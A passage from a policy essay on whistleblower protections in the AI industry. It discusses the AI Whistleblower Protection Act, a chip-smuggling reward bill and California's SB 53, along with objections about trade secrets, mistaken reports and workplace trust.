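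In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers would only have to act in good faith, not prove that anyone had broken the law. They could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if it did not act. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use a contract to remove these rights. This limit on contracts would address agreements like OpenAI's more directly than SB 53 does. Twenty-two groups have backed the bill, but LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor.

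The chip bill, which would reward people who report illegal exports such as the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China, has gone further. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, says that the Senate passed it unanimously. The bill would require the Commerce Department's export bureau to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the Senate's annual defence bill incorporated three other measures on chip exports in July 2026, but not this one.

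Percentage rewards suit smuggling better than they suit SB 53, because the bureau can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. For a shipment worth 100 million dollars, the fine could reach 200 million and the reward 60 million. The bureau also badly needs insiders. Grunewald notes that in June 2025 one American officer was responsible for inspections across Southeast Asia and Australasia. The main weakness is that many smugglers are small foreign resellers, and a whistleblower gets no share of a fine the bureau cannot collect.

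### Secrets, mistakes and trust

AI companies object that whistleblowers may reveal trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told Winshell that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. These concerns are a good reason for caution about disclosures to the press, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors from a confidential channel to the state. Federal law already protects employees and contractors who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. The institute notes that SB 53 does not require officials to keep external reports confidential. California could make its channels safer for both sides by adding that requirement.

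Some worry that large rewards would tempt people to stage a breach. Grunewald replies that conspirators who caused a $10 million fine would receive at most $3 million back. An employee could still gain by secretly causing the employer to break a rule, but Grunewald knows of no such case in similar programmes.

Whistleblowers in AI are more likely to make honest mistakes, because an alarming test result may have an innocent explanation and few people can judge the risk. Beri and Baker suggest an advisory body that would help employees decide, before they report, whether they have reasonable grounds. The agency would also need its own experts. Officials lose some staff time if they quickly dismiss a mistaken report, but they could delay a safe model if they believe it.

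The third objection is that whistleblower laws damage trust inside companies. The Out of Control blog post *More on SB 53* argues that the law's provisions have serious side effects and that California already had strong general protections. Managers who fear reports may tell fewer people about a problem, which would make it harder to fix and leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Large rewards could make this worse if employees went straight to the government to claim them.

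The SEC tries to keep employees from bypassing their managers for an award by allowing larger awards for people who report internally first, and it can still pay them if the company then reports the violation itself. Protection from retaliation gives employees no financial reason to bypass their managers, so this objection to it is weaker. SB 53 may even encourage companies to tell staff when they have reported an incident, since employees who don't know may go to the attorney general.
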